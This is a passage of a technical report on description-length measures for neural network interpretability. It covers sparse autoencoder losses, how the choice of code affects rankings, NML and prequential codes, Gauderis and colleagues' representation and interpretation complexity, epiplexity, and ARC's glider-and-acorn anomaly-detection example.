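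The closest work on interventions is *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests whether the geometry of a dictionary predicts how strongly someone has to push a feature to change a model's behaviour. The crowding of a feature's direction by its neighbours predicted this to some extent, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In one model, Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature worked at all, and the signal weakened in deep layers. A property of the dictionary can therefore give some information about interventions before anyone runs them, but no one has tested whether the number of bits does.

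### What the loss does better

The great advantage of the SAE loss is that people can train on it. It needs one pass through the SAE per batch of activations, has a gradient almost everywhere, and works for dictionaries of millions of features. The bits that description length counts for names and rounded activities provide no useful gradient, and neither does L0.

Researchers have therefore used description length mostly to choose among SAEs that they trained with a different objective. This takes a lot of compute, since Fel and colleagues needed 288 training runs to draw their curves for one layer of one model. And if every candidate was trained with a sparsity penalty, the animal-and-bird hierarchy may be missing from all of them, in which case choosing the one with the shortest description will not recover it.

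Straight-through estimation, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, is one way to put the entropy into the loss, as Ayonrinde and colleagues propose. Something like this should be possible, because Ramírez and Sapiro minimised code length directly. They alternated between improving the activities and improving the dictionary, holding the other fixed each time, and let the number of features grow or shrink. They needed smooth formulas for the code lengths, much as APD needed smooth stand-ins for the number and rank of its components.

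Their data were small image patches, with 64 pixels each in their example, and even at that size it is hard to search for the best set of active features. They describe the method as free of parameters because the user no longer has to tune the sparsity or the dictionary size, but they still fixed the rounding step for activities at 16 and set two constants in the code by hand. These choices probably matter less than λ. However, a code's assumptions are harder to see than the single tuning parameter of an L1 penalty because they are spread over several places.

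For now, it is reasonable to train with the reconstruction-plus-sparsity loss and use description length to compare explanations of different sizes. The two measures mostly agree when size and sparsity are fixed, and the loss takes far less compute.

### Failures that both share without rules

Most published bit counts for SAEs omit L(rules | features), so they share some of the loss's faults. A feature that no later layer uses, such as the "French" direction in the earlier example, improves both the bit count and the loss if it helps reconstruct the activations. So does a feature like the answer neuron in the parity network, which holds the result of a long computation that the explanation leaves out.

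Neither score measures how complicated a feature is to compute. Dooms and colleagues train autoencoders with quadratic features, which can respond to combinations of directions. In 768 dimensions, an unrestricted quadratic feature has about 295,000 coefficients, while a linear one has 768. L0, L1 and the bits for the activities are still the same for both features if they are active on the same inputs. Dooms and colleagues argue that researchers need to measure the complexity of features as well as their activity. They call description length the natural candidate, provided that the type of feature has a well-defined length. They restrict most of their features to sums of a few simple squares, which keeps that length small.

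Both scores also leave out how features combine in later layers. Ma, Mei and Sala measured this across three language models and six behaviours in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the output changed. Then they tried to predict the effect of removing new subsets by adding up the effects of the individual features.

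Adding the effects of single features predicted their combined effect well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. SAE features were closer to additive than random rotations of the same directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, even though the SAE loss has no term for later layers. Including pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996. In a harder test, which combined features to steer a model on exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587 with single effects and 0.779 with pairs.

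Sixteen features have 120 pairs, so the better prediction needs 120 more numbers for each prompt. At 7 bits each, they take 840 bits, more than half of what the GPT-2 SAE needs to list all its active features on a token. An SAE whose features needed none of these numbers would be a much simpler explanation of the model's behaviour. But if it had the same L0, error and dictionary size, it would score no better on the loss or on a bit count that leaves out the rules.

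## How far the verdict depends on the code, and whether short explanations can be understood

Two researchers who agree on the network, the data and the target can still rank the same two explanations in opposite orders if they count bits under different codes. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much the choice of code can matter, but the limit is usually too loose to help with features and circuits.

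### Changing the language

The most general kind of code is a programming language, in which the description length of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. Suppose the shortest Python program for a dataset takes 5,000 bits. Someone who has to use LISP can write a Python interpreter in LISP and attach the Python program. If the interpreter takes 80,000 bits, the shortest LISP program takes at most 85,000. The same interpreter works for every dataset, so for any two general-purpose languages A and B,

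|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K is the length of the shortest program for the data x, and c does not depend on x. This is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) interprets the constant as the length of such an interpreter.

Opinions differ on how reassuring this is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) accepts that the constant may be large but treats it as irrelevant for long enough data. Kolmogorov thought even the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* could be considered practically unique. A long novel still takes millions of bits after compression, so an 80,000-bit interpreter makes little difference. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, and that the theorem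 gives no rate at which the two lengths converge.

Comparing two explanations is harder than measuring one. A change of language could lengthen the better explanation by the length of one interpreter and shorten its rival by the length of another, so the order is certain to survive only if the gap exceeds the two lengths combined. In practice the gap can be smaller than that. The extended circuit for GPT-2's mistakes with names, for example, gave a description about 300 bits shorter than the hand-built circuit did, and any interpreter for a realistic language is longer than 300 bits.

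More data help only if they widen the gap between two explanations' description lengths. If one explanation saves one bit per token over the other, its savings will eventually exceed any constant. But if both leave the same residual, the gap consists entirely of bits for features and rules, and more data won't change it. Many of the rival explanations for the XOR network leave the same residual.

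Published bit counts for SAEs and circuits lack even this guarantee, because they do not use general-purpose languages. Grünwald gives two reasons for avoiding such languages in practice: no program can find the shortest program for every dataset, and with small samples the result can depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Restricted codes have computable lengths, but the difference between two of them can grow with the data. For instance, the Laplace code for SAE activities took about 17,000 bits per token, compared with 1,100 for a code that first specifies which features are active.

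The protection against accidental fits depends less on the choice of code than the ranking of explanations does. The no-hypercompression inequality holds for any code fixed in advance, and if a researcher tries four codes and keeps the most favourable, two more bits account for the choice. So both researchers may be right that their preferred explanation beats chance, even though they disagree about which is better.

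### Precision and order

The number of bits per activity is one choice that can reverse a ranking. Compare the layer 8 SAE for GPT-2 with an imaginary one that has the same error but only 4,096 features, of which 76 are active:

| Bits per token | 4,096 features, 76 active | 25,000 features, 65 active |
|---|---|---|
| List of active features, 3 bits per activity | 1,140 | 1,145 |
| List of active features, 7 bits per activity | 1,444 | 1,405 |
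| Exact count of feature sets, 3 bits per activity | 769 | 842 |
| Exact count of feature sets, 7 bits per activity | 1,073 | 1,102 |

The first two rows use the formula L0 × (B + log₂ D). The smaller SAE needs fewer bits to identify each feature, but it uses 11 more activities per token, and these take more bits as the precision rises. Its description is therefore shorter at precisions below about 3.4 bits per activity and longer above that.

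The last two rows leave out the order of the active features. Encoding that order takes 370 bits for the smaller SAE's 76 features and 302 bits for the larger SAE's 65, so leaving it out shortens the smaller SAE's description more. The smaller SAE then has the shorter description at both precisions, and would fall behind only at about 10 bits per activity. At 7 bits, the larger SAE has the shorter description under the first code only because that code wastes more bits on the smaller one.

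Using the exact count removes this kind of waste. Choosing the precision is harder. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, the tolerance determines the precision, but it need not be the same for both SAEs. If the rounding errors of active features add up independently, an SAE with 76 active features needs about 0.11 more bits for each activity to match the total error of one with 65. That adds 8.6 bits per token, more than the smaller SAE's lead of 5 bits in the first row.

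Reordering the features in an SAE's dictionary also leaves the SAE working the same way, but a code that sends the directions one after another has a different message for each of the 25,000! possible orders. This wastes log₂(25,000!), or about 329,000 bits. That is negligible next to the dictionary's 134 million bits but large for a circuit, since the same number of bits could encode about 9,000 edges. It also biases comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary of 4,096 features wastes only 43,000 bits, so the comparison puts the larger dictionary at an unfair disadvantage of 286,000 bits. The sender and receiver can avoid the waste by agreeing to sort the directions, because each direction then narrows down what the next can be.

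### Codes that leave less to choose

Statisticians have developed codes that remove some of these choices. The record of 40 inputs from the start of this report shows how they work. For that record, a two-part code that stated the observed frequencies took 6 bits more than a code that treated the four features as equally likely.

That two-part code wasted codewords on counts that add up to more than 40 and, even after the receiver knew the counts, on records that didn't match them. In a *prequential code*, the sender and receiver both predict each input from the previous ones, and the sender encodes the input using that prediction, so the sender never has to state the frequencies. One simple rule gives each feature a probability of (times it has been active + 1) / (inputs so far + 4). All four features start at ¼, and the predictions improve as the record grows.

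The *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) code takes a different approach. For every possible record x, it finds the frequencies that fit x best and the probability P_best(x) that they give to x. These probabilities add up to more than 1 over all records, so no code has the corresponding lengths. Dividing by their sum fixes this:

P_NML(x) = P_best(x) / Σ P_best(y)

For 40 inputs and four features, the sum is about 221, so every record takes log₂ 221 ≈ 7.8 bits more than it would if coded with the frequencies that fit it best. Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that no other code has a smaller excess in the worst case.

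| Code for the record of 40 inputs | Bits |
|---|---|
| Equal likelihood | 80 |
| Two-part code with three counts | 86 |
| Prequential code | 76.1 |
| NML code | 77.8 |

Both newer codes reverse the earlier verdict, even though the data are the same and so is the hypothesis that some features are more common than others.

NML also measures how many different datasets a family of hypotheses can fit, which a parameter count does not. Grünwald describes an example with two formulas from psychology for how strong a stimulus seems, y = axᵇ and y = a ln(x + b). Each has two parameters. Myung and colleagues generated many samples of four points from the second formula, with noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. The first formula fitted better in 67% of the samples. A code that spends a fixed number of bits on each parameter would add the same number of bits for both formulas and usually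 choose the wrong one. NML adds more bits for the first formula because it is more flexible. The same problem could arise with rules in a circuit, where two kinds of rule may have equally many parameters but differ greatly in how easily they fit accidental patterns.

Grünwald uses these codes to answer the charge that MDL is arbitrary. He argues that researchers cannot choose whatever code they like, because the refined theory prescribes one. This answer is convincing for a few well-behaved families, such as the frequencies above, but much less so for features and circuits.

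The NML sum is infinite for most families that describe unbounded numbers, including a Gaussian with an unknown mean, and network activations are usually treated as unbounded. Grünwald and Roos solve this with a *luckiness function*, which gives some parameter values more weight. The code is then short if the data turn out as the researcher hoped, and longer otherwise. But the researcher has to choose the function, often partly by judgement. Prequential codes also need a starting guess, although it matters less as data accumulate. In the example, adding ½ instead of 1 to each count changes the code length from 76.1 to 77.4 bits.

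The standard results also require families to meet regularity conditions. An SAE probably does not meet them, because swapping two features, or changing the direction of one that is never active, leaves its reconstructions unchanged. Choosing among a huge number of families also still takes bits. To select k useful variables out of m, Grünwald and Roos first encode k and then encode which set of k variables was chosen, which takes log₂(m + 1) + log₂(m choose k) bits in total. This favours small sets, and they describe the preference as a hope that a few variables will predict well enough, not a belief that the truth is sparse.

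The most serious limitation for interpretability is that these codes no longer include a hypothesis. The record takes 77.8 bits in total, but no part of the message contains the frequencies. Similarly, a one-part code could rank two families of circuits without giving separate lengths for features and rules. Anyone who wants an explanation to read still has to select one from the higher-ranked family.

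### What Gauderis and colleagues prove

Even if everyone agreed on a code, the shortest explanation might be one that nobody can follow. Gauderis and colleagues address this by dividing the length of an explanation in two. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed for the parts and the way they connect:

L_rep = L(wiring) + Σ L(component)

*Interpretation complexity*, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how to translate the components' behaviour into terms a person understands. It depends on what that person already knows.

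Their one numerical example is a small classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. It could be a single matrix, or it could send some inputs through a bottleneck that feeds both the animal scores and the colour scores. A third version has separate paths for animals and colours. Gauderis and colleagues spend 16 bits on each box or wire and 8 on each parameter. The last column repeats their calculation with 2 bits per parameter:

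| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits (8 per parameter) | Bits (2 per parameter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 560 |
| Shared bottleneck | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 576 |
| Separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 544 |

The separate paths have fewer connections and fewer parameters than the bottleneck, so they are shorter under any code of this type. How the single matrix compares with the other two depends more on the code. At 2 bits per parameter, it is already shorter than the bottleneck, and at 1 bit it is the shortest of the three.

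Gauderis and colleagues prove that the length of the final explanation is at most L_rep + L_int. They first show that describing the whole classifier takes no more bits than describing its parts and their wiring, then that translating this description into human terms adds no more bits than describing the translation takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality behind the second step with an added constant, so in a general-purpose language the bound holds only up to a constant that depends on the language.

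Lowering an upper bound does not always lower the quantity it bounds. If one version has a bound of 2,000 bits and another has a bound of 1,500, the shortest explanation could still take 900 bits for the first and 1,200 for the second. The bound is useful mainly because researchers can calculate it.

The *parsimony criterion* follows from the definitions. Restructuring a network does not increase L_rep + L_int if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Replacing the bottleneck with separate paths saves 80 bits, which is worthwhile unless the new parts take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the two tasks makes interpretation no harder, which is plausible here.

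For a real network, nobody knows how to measure L_int. Gauderis and colleagues therefore state a condition under which it can be ignored, which is that whenever one version has a shorter code than another, it must also be at least as easy to interpret. They prove that under this condition, every restructuring that shortens the code meets the criterion. But checking the condition requires knowing how hard each version is for people to interpret, which the code was supposed to make unnecessary. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their example does not satisfy the condition.

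Two further ideas support the approach, though neither has been proved for any particular network. The first is a conjecture, the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with knowledge of a certain kind. The formal results do not assume it, but without something like it there is little reason to expect short explanations to be understandable. The second is a result from Danhofer and colleagues, which Gauderis and colleagues cite as a reason to expect wiring diagrams of manageable size. Neural networks can efficiently approximate functions made up of many small functions that each depend on only a few variables, and every function that a computer can calculate efficiently is of this type. This shows that a manageable diagram exists for such a function, but a trained network may compute the function in some other way.

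The paper has no large experiment, so it is still unknown whether its approach produces explanations that people find clearer. Its comparison of existing methods shows a tension between keeping explanations simple and matching the parts of the original network. Transcoders have to match each layer separately, so they can't represent a mechanism that spans several layers. Attribution graphs only have to match the network's overall behaviour, so they can be simpler, but their parts may not correspond to anything in the original network.

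### Short but hard to follow

Gauderis and colleagues accept that a short description can be hard to interpret. One reason is that a code may favour parts that are active most of the time. When each activity takes only a few bits, using more of them adds little length, so the list code at 3 bits gave a shorter description with 76 active features than with 65. In the extreme case, every feature is active on every input, as with principal components, and a person has to consider all of them at once.

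The experiment on handwritten digits is somewhat reassuring, because the SAEs with the most active features did not have the shortest descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity in addition to shortness.

A concept's description can also be short for one reader and long for another. Suppose a feature is active on the 25 prime numbers below 100. A reader who has never heard of primes needs a definition or a list, and listing an arbitrary set of 25 numbers out of 100 takes 78 bits. If the reader already knows the concept, its name is enough, which takes about 15 bits in a vocabulary of 30,000 words. A network may also use a concept that has no name in any language. The feature could then have a very short definition in terms of the network's weights and still take people a long time to learn.

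Gauderis and colleagues reply that researchers can build their expectations into the code by giving shorter codewords to the kinds of parts they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Readers who find this too close to wishful thinking can treat it as a luckiness function. If the network doesn't work as the researchers hoped, the code is longer than necessary, but the worst-case guarantees still hold.

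By the Kraft inequality, a code that reserves one millionth of its total probability for dense explanations makes each of them about 20 bits longer. This penalty would rarely change a comparison in which the description lengths differ by thousands of bits. To overturn a difference of 1,000 bits, the penalty would have to be at least that large. The ranking would then depend more on the researcher's expectations than on the network, so those expectations need evidence of their own, such as tests of how well people predict what a feature will do.

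### The work of decoding

A bit count also ignores how long the receiver takes to decode the message. As noted earlier, GPT-2's weights and the text together give a very short description of its activations, but the receiver has to run the whole network. Finzi and colleagues deal with this by limiting the receiver's computing time. They consider only programs P that can generate samples and calculate the probability of any dataset within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

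|P| + average of −log₂ P(data)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that a receiver with this much time can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which covers everything that looks random to that receiver.

For example, a pseudorandom number generator can turn a short seed into a million bits. A short message containing the generator and the seed is enough to reproduce all of them. But if the generator is secure, no efficient program can distinguish its output from coin tosses without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient programs such output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, which matches the impression that it contains nothing to learn.

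A time limit can also change which features appear in the best description. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and simple rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. With unlimited time, the shortest description of a long run is the starting grid and the rules, which need not mention the *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally. A receiver who doesn't have time to simulate every cell does better with a description of which objects occur and how they move. This description is longer, but closer to what a person would call an explanation.

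Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simpler systems of this kind, with a single row of 64 cells. They trained language models to predict the state of the row after 48 steps under three rules. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so there was little structure or randomness to find. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the data seemed entirely random. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which indicated a lot of structure and some randomness. The three rules are equally short, so a description length without a time limit would hardly distinguish them.

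Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity as a direction for future work, because ordinary description length assumes unlimited computing power and so models people poorly. Nobody has yet turned epiplexity into a score for circuits. Finzi and colleagues designed it to compare training datasets, and in their measurements the best program is itself a trained neural network whose learned structure is still uninterpreted. A time limit rules out explanations that take too long to use, but some fast programs are also incomprehensible. Finzi and colleagues note that their definition can work with other restrictions on the program. Restricting the program to named features and short rules might bring epiplexity closer to what interpretability needs.

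Measuring epiplexity again requires choosing a code. The easier method uses a prequential code. It takes the bits used to encode the data while the model is still learning and subtracts the bits the finished model would use. In the record of 40 inputs, this gives 76.1 − 70.1 = 6 bits for what the code learned about the frequencies, whereas the two-part code used 16 bits for them. Finzi and colleagues admit that the method is not rigorous. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound, and a program of the resulting length may not run within the time limit.

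The more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between the two at every step. This gives an actual code for the student with a known running time, but it typically takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential estimate. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones. Both methods ranked datasets similarly, particularly datasets of the same type, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the sizes.

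### Gliders and acorns

An explanation can be short, readable and quick to use but pick out a slightly different concept from the one the researcher had in mind. Paul Christiano explores this in ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), where he imagines scientists who see only two sensors in a Game of Life grid, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. B fires 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times more often than expected by chance. The scientists suspect that an object travels between the sensors. They train a model to predict the readings and look inside it for the cause.

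If the model works by simulating the grid, the scientists can explain most of the pattern by arguing that gliders sometimes form at the start, meet nothing on the way, and pass both sensors. To find out whether a glider caused a particular reading, they can check whether those events took place in the simulation. In Christiano's illustration, gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, and the rest comes from *acorns*, small patterns that grow and happen to set off both sensors. If the scientists used an explanation that included both, they would mistake acorns for gliders.

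ARC first hoped that the simplest argument for most of the correlation would leave out rare causes like acorns. ARC considers this approach better than other ways of simplifying such a detector, but stopped focusing on it because they do not think it always works.

A made-up example shows two ways it could fail. Suppose a clause about acorns takes 60 bits, and each reading caused by an acorn takes 12 more bits to encode without the clause. Five such readings are enough to justify the clause. If one reading in 10,000 comes from an acorn, the shortest total description will include acorns once the data contain about 50,000 readings. Collecting more data therefore makes the explanation more complete but the glider detector worse. Accepting any argument that covers 99.9% of the correlation avoids this, since gliders alone cover that much. But this can still fail if one short rule covers both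 gliders and acorns, because leaving acorns out would then take extra bits and the simplest argument would include them.

ARC instead looks for any argument, short or long, that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data without covering the new example. If it finds one, it flags the example as possibly not a glider. It always flags an acorn, because the argument without its clause about acorns still explains 99.99% of the correlation.

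This method also makes mistakes. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The method would probably flag gliders from a gun too, because in the usual argument, gliders form at random at the start. Christiano suggests focusing on the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it, but he isn't sure this will work.

A second problem is that an argument can avoid covering any example by adding an irrelevant condition. Suppose cell 33,004 is alive in the new example but rarely in the training data. An argument that explains the correlation only when that cell is dead still covers almost all of the training data but not the new example, so even a genuine glider would be flagged. Christiano acknowledges that choosing the simplest argument might prevent this, but ARC hopes to rule out such conditions through the structure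 of the argument. A bit count penalises them only slightly, since naming one cell out of a million takes 20 bits.
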